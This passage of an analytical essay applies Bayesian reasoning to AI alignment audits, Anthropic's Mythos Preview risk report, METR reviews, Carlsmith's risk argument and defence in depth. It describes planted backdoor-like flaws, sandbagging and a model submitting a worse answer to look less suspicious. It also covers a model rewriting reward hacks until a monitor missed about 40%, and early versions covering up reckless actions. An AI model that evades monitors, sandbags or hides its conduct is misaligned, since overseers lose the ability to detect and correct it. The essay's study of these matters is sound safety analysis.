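If an audit flags 10% of systems with misaligned goals and also 10% of systems without them, both kinds are equally likely to pass. A pass should then not change anyone's belief about whether the system has misaligned goals, even if the audit took months and filled a hundred pages.

The prior matters at least as much as the audit. A reader who starts with a 30% probability that the system is misaligned needs an excellent audit to get down to 4.5%, roughly where the less worried reader started. Someone who finds the risk argument very convincing might start at 95%. The same audit should bring her down to 68%, so she should take the audit seriously, but she can still reasonably think the system is probably misaligned.

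The odds of misalignment are the probability that a system is misaligned divided by the probability that it isn't. A clean audit divides these odds by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), whatever the prior. This factor is 9 for the best audit in the table and 1.8 for the middling one. If an audit misses half of all misaligned systems, a clean result can at most halve the odds, even if the audit never raises a false alarm.

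The same rule applies to a failed audit. If the best audit in the table raises an alarm, a prior of 5% that a system is misaligned should rise only to about 32%, because false alarms from the many harmless systems outnumber true alarms from the few misaligned ones. Anyone who cites an audit in an argument about risk therefore needs to consider its false-alarm rate if the system failed and its detection rate if the system passed.

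### Measuring what the audit adds

A developer with a prior of 5% can run a worthless audit and then truthfully report 95% confidence that her model has no misaligned goals. She had the same confidence before she started. To avoid giving the audit credit for the prior, one can measure how much the evidence changed the probability of a claim. Two such measures bear the names of the philosopher Ellery Eells and the economist John Maynard Keynes. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, they are:

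- Eells: *P*(*C* given *E*) − *P*(*C*)
- Keynes: log [*P*(*C* given *E*) / *P*(*C*)]

The Eells and Keynes measures are both zero for the worthless audit, but they can disagree about which of two useful audits changed belief more. If an audit with a 90% detection rate comes back clean, a reader who started with a 5% probability that the system has misaligned goals should lower it by 4.4 percentage points, and a reader who started at 30% should lower it by 25.5 points. By the Eells measure, the audit had a much larger effect on the second reader. But the first reader's probability fell by a factor of 8.6 and the second's by a factor of only 6.6, so by the Keynes measure the audit had a slightly larger effect on the first.

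The Eells measure is useful for comparing expected harm, because a 25-point fall in the probability of a disaster prevents more expected harm than a 4-point fall. The Keynes measure is more sensitive when the probabilities are small. Lowering a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is a change of only 0.09 percentage points on the Eells measure, but it is a tenfold improvement, which may be well worth making if the risk is of a catastrophe. A drawback of the Keynes measure is that it depends on how the developer words the claim. If she claims that the system has *no* misaligned goals, the same audit that cut her 5% probability of misaligned goals by a factor of 8.6 raises the probability of her claim by a factor of only 1.05.

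Both measures depend on the prior as well as the audit, whereas the factor of 9 by which the audit divides the odds depends only on the audit. A developer who wants to persuade people who disagree with her about the prior would do better to publish her estimates of the detection and false-alarm rates, so that they can update from their own priors.

### Auditing games

Researchers who want to measure a detection rate, like those who train probes for harmful goals, have few known examples to work with. In an auditing game, they therefore deliberately give a model a hidden flaw and see whether investigators can find it. Anthropic calls such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans.

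Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes these exercises:

| Model under audit | Flaw | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Subtle misalignment that its makers worked hard to conceal | Human investigators | They found the flaw and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Odd behaviours that its instructions told it to display | Automated, with no human help | 7 successes in 10 |
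| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment produced by realistic variants of normal training | Automated | All four looked less well aligned than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, plus two harmless models | Training to undermine Anthropic, with no training to conceal it | A human working with an automated agent | They identified all three and didn't flag the harmless two |
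| A more recent model | Putting bugs into code, but only after several sessions that share a memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | The audit missed it |

The Haiku exercise comes from work that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Its makers trained the model on fake documents describing invented biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. Anthropic says this is the only one of its major exercises whose makers tried very hard to make the flaw difficult to discover.

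The exercises involved different models, flaws and methods, so their combined result of 15 successes in 19 attempts (79%) doesn't estimate a single detection rate. The samples are also very small. An audit that catches only 37% of misaligned models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, so the Sonnet 4.5 result can't rule out a rate that low. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, a clean result from such an audit would lower the probability of misalignment only from 5% to 3.6%. The 7 successes in 10 are compatible with detection rates from about 35% to 93%.

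There is even less information about false alarms. Nobody flagged either of the two harmless models, but that is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. In the Sonnet 4 exercise, a brief manual review found alarming, deceptive behaviour in all four misaligned models, and less severe but still concerning behaviour in all four comparison models. Anthropic attributes the latter to how it had trained the comparison models. That may be right, but the finding still shows how much an audit's result can depend on how severe behaviour must be before investigators flag a model.

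### Whether a planted flaw is a fair test

Even with a thousand auditing games, an auditor would need a reason to think that planted flaws resemble natural ones. METR argued in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the exercises then available did little to show that an audit would catch subtle misalignment. The behaviours in those exercises were broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger, so METR found it unsurprising that investigators could catch them, especially if they could also read the training data. It doubted whether they would catch something rarer or more sophisticated.

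Some planted flaws are easy to find for reasons that wouldn't apply to natural ones. A model instructed to behave oddly may reveal its instructions. The three models that aimed to undermine Anthropic had not been trained to hide that aim. Natural flaws may be harder to find, because developers usually penalise bad behaviour when they see it during training. As Anthropic points out, any misaligned behaviour that arises in training and survives is therefore more likely to be careful or covert. The models in most of the exercises were also considerably less capable than Mythos Preview.

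A planted flaw can also be unusually hard to find, since its makers can design it around the audit. This seems to have happened with the model that used a memory file, whose makers chose the strategy because an audit would have trouble detecting it. A natural flaw would probably not be so well suited to evading the audit. Anthropic adds that its monitoring of real use detects this model's harmful behaviour, that its monitoring of training detects the data used to create it, and that the behaviour wouldn't arise in the way its staff currently use models. These are decent reasons not to treat the miss as a disaster, but the audit followed the procedure that auditors use in practice and still missed the flaw.

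Anthropic's tests of its monitoring systems, which are separate from its audits, show how much a detection rate can depend on what whoever is trying to evade detection knows. A monitor that looks for reward hacking during training reliably detected about 90% of the realistic examples Anthropic tried. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite detected hacks to make them harder to spot. With one attempt per hack, it never got one below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded with about 40% of them. In a separate test, the monitor that watches Mythos Preview in use caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks that a model had written, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member had devised.

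A detection rate applies to a particular kind of flaw in a system with particular abilities and knowledge. A developer who quotes 90% should say which kind of flaw the figure covers.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026 and revised it slightly three days later. Staff used the model heavily for coding and other work, often with little supervision, but only a limited group of customers had access. Anthropic assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that made later disasters more likely, for instance by undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself to an outside server. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

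The argument had two main supports, that the model probably wouldn't try such things and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did. The first is a premise about values, and the case for it is roughly this:

1. The audit and the monitoring of real use inside the company turned up no hidden misaligned goals.
2. If the model had such goals, Anthropic would probably have detected them.
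3. So the model probably has no such goals.

This argument's conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise about the prior, because the second premise includes the word "probably". The conclusion would follow with certainty if that word were removed and the first premise were certain, so the argument looks like a slightly cautious version of a valid one. The reader who started with a 95% probability of misaligned goals can accept both premises, with a detection rate of 90%, and still put that probability at 68%.

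Anthropic draws some of the missing support from its experience with earlier models. Those models were widely used for a long time without warning signs of persistent misaligned goals, which suggests that Anthropic's way of making models doesn't tend to produce such goals. Anthropic has also deliberately tried to produce misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training don't readily create coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic now gives the first argument less weight because the jump in ability from the previous model to Mythos Preview was unusually large, and it says the second relied on much weaker models.

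The clean record of earlier models and the clean audit of Mythos Preview are both good evidence only if misaligned goals would have been detected. If a model could hide its goals from every method Anthropic has, the record would give less support for a low prior, and the audit would be weaker evidence too. Earlier models were less able to hide anything, so the two arguments aren't identical, but treating them as fully independent risks counting the same premise twice.

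#### Could the model have hidden its goals?

Anthropic considers two ways the model could have had dangerous tendencies that nobody noticed. It might have concealed them, or the situations that bring them out might never have come up. In Bayes' rule terms, these are the two ways a detection rate can fall below 100%.

Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview isn't good enough at keeping secrets to hide misalignment. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models wrote out long reasoning, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. In another test, Anthropic gave each model a password to keep secret, and an automated investigator tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could reliably keep the password secret.

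These results are reassuring, but perhaps less than they first seem. In both tests, the model's instructions contained the secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a secret may be harder to keep than a goal the model never has to put into words. Carrying out a complicated side task unseen is also much harder than not mentioning a goal. When researchers encouraged the model to attempt a side task only if it was confident of success, it attempted only one task and succeeded at it about 35% of the time. A similar prompt made the model less successful in another test, so this result may have been a fluke.

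Anthropic also found that a technical error had let the programs that score the model during training see its private reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Such training could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, is a more awkward problem. Anthropic measures the model's ability to hide things by asking it to hide things. If the model had misaligned goals and could hide them, it would have a motive to do badly on these tests. The evidence that it couldn't deceive the auditors therefore depends partly on the assumption that it wasn't deceiving them. Anthropic recognises this and gives an independent reason to doubt that the model was sandbagging. Scores on the secret side tasks have risen plausibly from one model to the next, and only a very skilful deceiver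 could fake a result that fitted the trend, especially without ever writing about the plan. On the other hand, Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor at keeping the password and at performing an action at a chosen low rate, which Anthropic calls surprising. In one transcript from a different test, the model deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious.

I don't think this makes the argument circular beyond repair, but it does limit what the argument can achieve.

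A model able to fake a believable trend would have to be far better at deception than anything else about it suggests. A reader can reasonably think this unlikely, but that is a judgement about plausibility, which the test scores can't confirm.

#### Could the audit have missed the right situation?

Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues similar misaligned goals in most of what it does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular situations. It thinks coherent misalignment is more dangerous but also easier to detect, because auditors have many chances to observe a goal that is active nearly everywhere. An audit might never test the situations that trigger a narrow flaw, and the model might behave well in all the situations it does test.

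A clean audit can lower the probability of coherent misalignment much more than that of context-dependent misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that coherent misalignment has a prior of 2% and the audit detects it 90% of the time, while context-dependent misalignment has a prior of 3% and the audit detects it 30% of the time. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean audit lowers the first to about 0.2% but the second only to about 2.4%. The total falls from 5% to 2.6%, and more than nine tenths of what remains is context-dependent. If Anthropic is right that this kind is less dangerous, the clean audit is more reassuring than the fall in the total suggests.

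Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring real use inside the company to detect narrow flaws. This also avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. But monitoring can miss a flaw that might appear only if staff start using the model in new ways.

Mythos Preview is a real example of what such monitoring can find. Early versions sometimes took reckless measures to get round an obstacle in a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to cover up what they had done. Anthropic says it saw the most concerning early behaviour during internal use, not in its suite of evaluations. It also admits it didn't know how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it. The flaw arose naturally, and the tests had not revealed how serious it was.

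Rarity may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need at least 1.5 million randomly chosen outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one example. A realistic audit can improve on this by concentrating on situations likely to cause trouble, but only if the auditors guess those situations correctly.

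Anthropic responded by adding training that penalises this kind of behaviour, and all the severe incidents it observed involved earlier versions. Such a fix makes the next audit harder to interpret. If a developer retrains a model whenever an audit finds something and stops when the audit is clean, any remaining flaws are ones the audit can't detect. Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping its audits and monitors out of training. It recreates a problem in a simple, separate test, develops the fix against that test, and trains on data that differs from both the test and the audit. This is sensible, but audit findings still influence training indirectly, as Anthropic acknowledges.

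#### "Moderate confidence"

From all this, Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It doesn't give a number for that confidence or for the detection rate. Moderate confidence is compatible with a "very low" risk because the confidence describes how far to trust the assessment. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast, where a forecaster may predict sunshine all day and add that such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20.

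Suppose that "moderate confidence" means about 80%. A reader with a 5% prior that something was wrong had more confidence than that before the audit, so she would find the phrase strangely modest. It fits much better with a prior of 30% and a detection rate of 50%, which leave a 19% chance that something is wrong. Anthropic may not have had any such figures in mind, and "unknown tendencies that would increase the risk" covers more than misaligned goals. But on this reading, the audit alone can't justify the conclusion. Much of the support for "very low" has to come from the claim that a dangerous tendency would rarely lead to serious harm, either because it would be mild or because monitoring would catch it.

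### What METR accepted and what it questioned

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with access to unpublished material. The earliest of them, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the models in use that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. The argument made three general claims about the main model, Claude Opus 4:

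- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially ones that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to another.

METR agreed with the claim about unreliability and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It mainly objected that a model might not need to reason in words to hide a misaligned goal. Planning a long act of sabotage may require written reasoning, but recognising a test and behaving well could be more like a reflex, which training might have taught the model without leaving a trace in its reasoning. If so, evidence that Opus 4 couldn't conceal complicated plans did little to show whether it could hide a misaligned goal during an audit. METR concluded that evaluation awareness might have affected the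 audit more than Anthropic claimed.

METR also worried that Anthropic had trained the model not to reward hack by penalising the cases it caught, which could have taught the model to avoid getting caught. Anthropic replied that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as reward hacking in its code, and argued that the mentions should have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide. METR regarded this evidence as weak because it didn't find it obvious what the two rates should be, whether or not the model was learning to hide.

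The review also improved the evidence. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR's independence had limits. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and it was able to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. Anthropic also checked the review before publication, though METR says the company made no changes to it.

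Despite its doubts, METR agreed that the risk was very low, citing experience with previous models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. These positions are consistent. As long as a misaligned system is no more likely than a harmless one to pass an audit, a reader who dismisses a clean result at worst returns to her prior. If her prior was 5%, her estimate goes back from 0.6% to 5%. Suppose she also thinks that a misaligned Opus 4 would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, because it was so unreliable at complicated work. Then the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000 without the audit and about 1 in 170,000 with it, and she might call both very low.

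A reader who agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4 because that model was too weak to do much damage can't easily apply the same reasoning to Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every task in its dangerous scenarios, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore argues that the model couldn't do these tasks secretly and reliably, rather than that it is generally incompetent. This argument depends much more on the claims about concealment that METR had questioned in the earlier report.

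The report on Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of Mythos Preview, came in between. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a revision it received on 3 March. The later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve the report in some places.

Anthropic has since raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its August 2026 risk report changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section in October. According to a summary in the newsletter thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

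Whether a reviewer's agreement independently confirms a developer's audit depends on the reviewer's reasons. If she checked how often the audit catches hidden goals and found the rate high, her agreement supports the audit. If she agreed because she already thought misaligned goals unlikely, or because the model was too weak to do much harm, she would have agreed without the audit, so her agreement isn't evidence that the next audit will catch anything.

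## Adding up the doubts across a whole argument

An argument usually needs several premises besides the one about values, and each adds some doubt. A reader can therefore find every premise fairly convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### When the conclusion needs every premise

Suppose a safety argument has two premises and needs both, and a reader gives each a probability of 90%. The probability that both are true depends on how the doubts are related:

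- If the premises are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change the probability of the other, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
- If at most one of the premises can be false, the doubts never overlap, and it is 100% − 10% − 10% = 80%.
- If the premises are either both true or both false, it is 90%.

The first calculation uses the product rule, which says to multiply the probabilities of independent premises. The second gives the lowest possible answer, and safety engineers call it the sum of doubts. If *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities that each premise is false, then

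*P*(all premises true) ≥ 1 − (*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d*<sub>n</sub>).

Adding the doubts counts any overlap more than once, so the total can be too large but never too small. The bound therefore holds however the premises are related, and it is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive. Barrett and colleagues, who take both methods from Assurance 2.0, mistakenly say that the bound assumes independence and is exact when the doubts are independent. Two independent doubts of 10% overlap 1% of the time, so together they amount to 19%, not 20%. People can use the bound without assuming independence, which is often the hardest assumption to defend.

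Barrett and colleagues apply both methods to their claim that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, to which they give made-up probabilities:

| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of its side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
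| Staff take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| There are no delays between these activities | (none) | 0.8 |

The product is about 0.17, which they round to 0.2. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts bound is −0.5, which they round up to 0. A bound of 0 means that the method guarantees no minimum probability, not that the claim is false. The probability that all seven components are true can't exceed 0.6, the probability of the least likely one, so a reader who doesn't know how the components are related could put the answer anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The same team and budget may be behind all three activities. If so, the activities would tend to succeed or fail together, and the answer would probably be higher than the product.

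For seven equally probable components to give 95% confidence overall, each would need to be about 99.3% probable. The two methods agree here to within 0.02 percentage points because small doubts hardly overlap. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach, and these seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case. For example, if a developer is 80% confident that her system has no harmful goals and her argument needs that premise, her confidence in the argument can't exceed 80%, however good the rest of it is.

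These figures are probabilities that all the premises are true, but a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. If monitoring took two days, revision took three and shutdown took one, the first claim would be false, but the system would still be offline within seven days. A confidence of 0.17 in the argument therefore doesn't mean that the developer has an 83% chance of missing her deadline.

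### Carlsmith's six premises

The same arithmetic applies to risk arguments. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over humans would achieve. He argues for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from six premises:

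| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in such ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
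| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith doesn't have to assume that the premises are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For any two claims, *P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*), and the same rule extends to six claims. Adding up the doubts doesn't help here, because they total 215%, which gives a lower bound of 0.

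In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had never claimed that it was very precise. When he assigned optimistic and pessimistic probabilities to all six premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Much of the uncertainty comes from the third premise, which is largely about what goals developers will manage to give their systems. Someone who gave that premise 80% instead of 40%, but agreed with him about everything else, would get 10%.

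Catastrophe could also happen if some of the six premises were false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

Doubts add up in the same way in risk arguments and safety arguments, but they do less to weaken the case for worrying. A 5% chance of existential catastrophe is still alarming, while a developer who is only 5% confident that her system is safe has no case for releasing it.

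### Whether splitting an argument into stages biases the answer

Yudkowsky thinks that calculations like this one tend to go wrong in a way he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. Somebody lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a small number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and put his chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

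The first problem is that one has to multiply conditional probabilities, a point Kaufman (2016) quotes from Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that, by Silver's reasoning, Trump should still have had only a 25% chance of passing the last two stages after he had passed the first four. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first looked. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Each stage considered separately has a 50% chance of being passed, and multiplying those chances gives 1 in 64 for all six. The actual chance is about 27%, because a strong candidate would probably pass them all.

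Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities, so he doesn't make this mistake openly. But he concedes that people may find it hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises were true, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from this habit.

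Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and he again got about 5%. If moderate numbers alone had produced his first answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he already had 5% in mind and was trying to keep his answers consistent. He also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. Soares objects that any one item on that list would be enough, so moderate probabilities now raise the estimated chance of survival. He would prefer a list of things that survival *requires*. His example includes at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival would be 22.5%.

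Carlsmith replies, in comments on the same page, that humanity might survive without all three, since a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem. He also thinks that some arguments really do have many separate requirements. For example, the claim that a shark will eat you during a lightning strike, just after you win the lottery, deserves a tiny probability. Dividing an argument well means splitting it where its real uncertainties are and, if a hidden factor links several stages, making that factor a premise. He thinks the AI argument needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives in time, that controlling its goals is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it.

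Carlsmith seems right that multiplying the premises' probabilities is legitimate, and Soares is right that people do it badly, but method explains little of the gap between their estimates. For the three-premise version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes about 77%. When he tried all six premises he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself. That drop is too small to account for the difference between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of the difference comes from the second and third premises, to which Carlsmith gives 35% and 20% and Soares gives 95% each. They disagree about how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals and how well people would cope with failure.

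Safety cases have the staging problem too. If a developer replaces one step at 90% confidence with ten smaller steps at 95% each, her overall confidence falls to about 60%, though she may only have been more thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest raising the result by hand because smaller steps are better justified, which works but adds more subjective judgement. It would be cleaner to ask whether she should be 99% confident in each smaller step.

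The bias can also run the other way. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that people can make an event look likely by listing many routes to it. Six independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a total probability of 47%, and adding more routes raises it further. Sceptics do the same when they list many ways in which humanity might be saved. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) recalls an older complaint that people faced with a chain of independent events fail to multiply the probabilities at all.

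### When the argument itself may be wrong

A reader can multiply the premises correctly and still overlook a flaw in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that experts who calculate the probability of a catastrophe are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, then

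*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a developer argues that her system has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The case where the argument holds adds about 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it fails adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and about nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails. If the developer refined her calculation until it gave 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

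A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals' papers do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They look for flaws in three places:

- **The theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.
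- **The model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Even careful safety reports contain such flaws. Before the RHIC particle collider started up in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the probability below 2 in a billion per year, but it relied on about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to rule out. The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth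 and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such collisions destroyed most planets. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the experts think. But when an estimate is close to zero, nearly any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. Doubt about an argument for near-certain doom pushes the estimate down in the same way. If somebody calculates a 99.9% risk, and a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument fails and a 20% risk if it does, she should settle on about 92%. Middling estimates hardly change; for example, a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument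 fails, with a 1% risk in that case, would reduce his 5% estimate to 4.6%.

The correction therefore matters most to developers who claim that a risk is tiny. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk of one in ten million per year is already unacceptable. Suppose the risk would be 1% if the safety argument failed. A developer could then meet that standard only if the argument had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. Few people could honestly claim such a low chance of failure for a single argument, least of all for one with a premise about values.

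The 1% is little more than a guess. Ord and colleagues say the most difficult term to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. A developer who estimates this risk as very low needs a reason that doesn't depend on the failed argument.

### When a second line of support helps

An extra premise can only lower confidence in an argument, but an extra argument for the same conclusion can raise it. Engineers speak of a multi-legged argument when each of several "legs" would be enough by itself. It fails only if every leg does, and for two legs the probability of that is

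*P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails given that the first has failed).

If each leg of the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the two are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if both rely on the same premise, and it has a 1 in 200 chance of being false, both fail at least 1 time in 200, however carefully the developer checks everything else.

Ord and colleagues describe a good example from the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2008 report by Giddings and Mangano first argued that several different physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. It then argued that black holes that did not decay could not lose their electric charge quickly, which they would have to do for the collider's black holes to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are harmless. Finally, it argued that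 even stable, uncharged black holes either would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues find the three together much stronger than any one alone, though they still want more analysis, since all the theories involved could be inadequate.

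Pieces of evidence for one premise combine in much the same way. The audit from the previous section, with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, divides the odds of misalignment by 9 when it comes back clean. For a second clean audit, the factor is

*P*(passes second, given harmless and passed first) / *P*(passes second, given misaligned and passed first).

With a prior of 5%, the results might be:

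| How the second audit relates to the first | Second factor | Probability of misalignment after both |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system that passed the first has a 10% chance of passing the second | 9 | 0.06% |
| It has a 50% chance | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| Every system that passed the first is certain to pass the second | 1 | 0.6% |

The first row describes evidence that is diverse in the relevant sense, while the audit in the last row wasn't worth paying for. Barrett and colleagues similarly allow two sub-claims to raise confidence in a claim if they rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. A system that recognises tests could pass two sets by different teams for the same reason. Monitoring the system in real use would be a better second source of evidence than another set of tests.

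### Methods that fail together

Developers combine several safety methods, just as they combine several arguments for safety, in the hope that one will work where another fails. This approach is called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the methods add no protection.

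A partial correlation can be nearly as bad. Suppose half of each method's failures happen in one condition that has a 5% probability and defeats all ten methods. The chance that everything fails is then about 5%, and adding ten more methods with the same weakness wouldn't reduce it.

Dung and Mai compare seven methods for aligning AI systems against seven conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. They train a model on human ratings of its answers, on another AI system's ratings, or on the judgements of a supervisor less capable than the model itself. All three may fail in the same five conditions:

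- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on some narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging work turns out to be not much easier than doing it.
- Systems generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

A developer who uses all three methods therefore has much less protection than she would if they were independent. Two other methods complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a system that was only pretending, but the debaters might collude. Collusion isn't a problem for representation engineering, which alters a network's internal representations directly, but this method might fail on a system that began pretending early. Dung and Mai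 see promise in combining the two, though nobody has shown that debate works in practice and both might fail if systems generalise badly. Six of the seven methods share that last weakness. The exception is a proposal for a system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than its competitors, so developers would be tempted not to use it.

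They call the analysis exploratory, and it is rough in places. They suggest in the text that deception could defeat five of the seven methods, but list only four in the table. They also count a condition as a weakness if a method has a non-negligible chance of failing in it. That could mean 2% or 90%, so nobody can calculate a correlation from their results. Still, the analysis shows that a developer with several layers of protection needs to explain how those layers would fare if the system were hiding its goals.

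### What the numbers are good for

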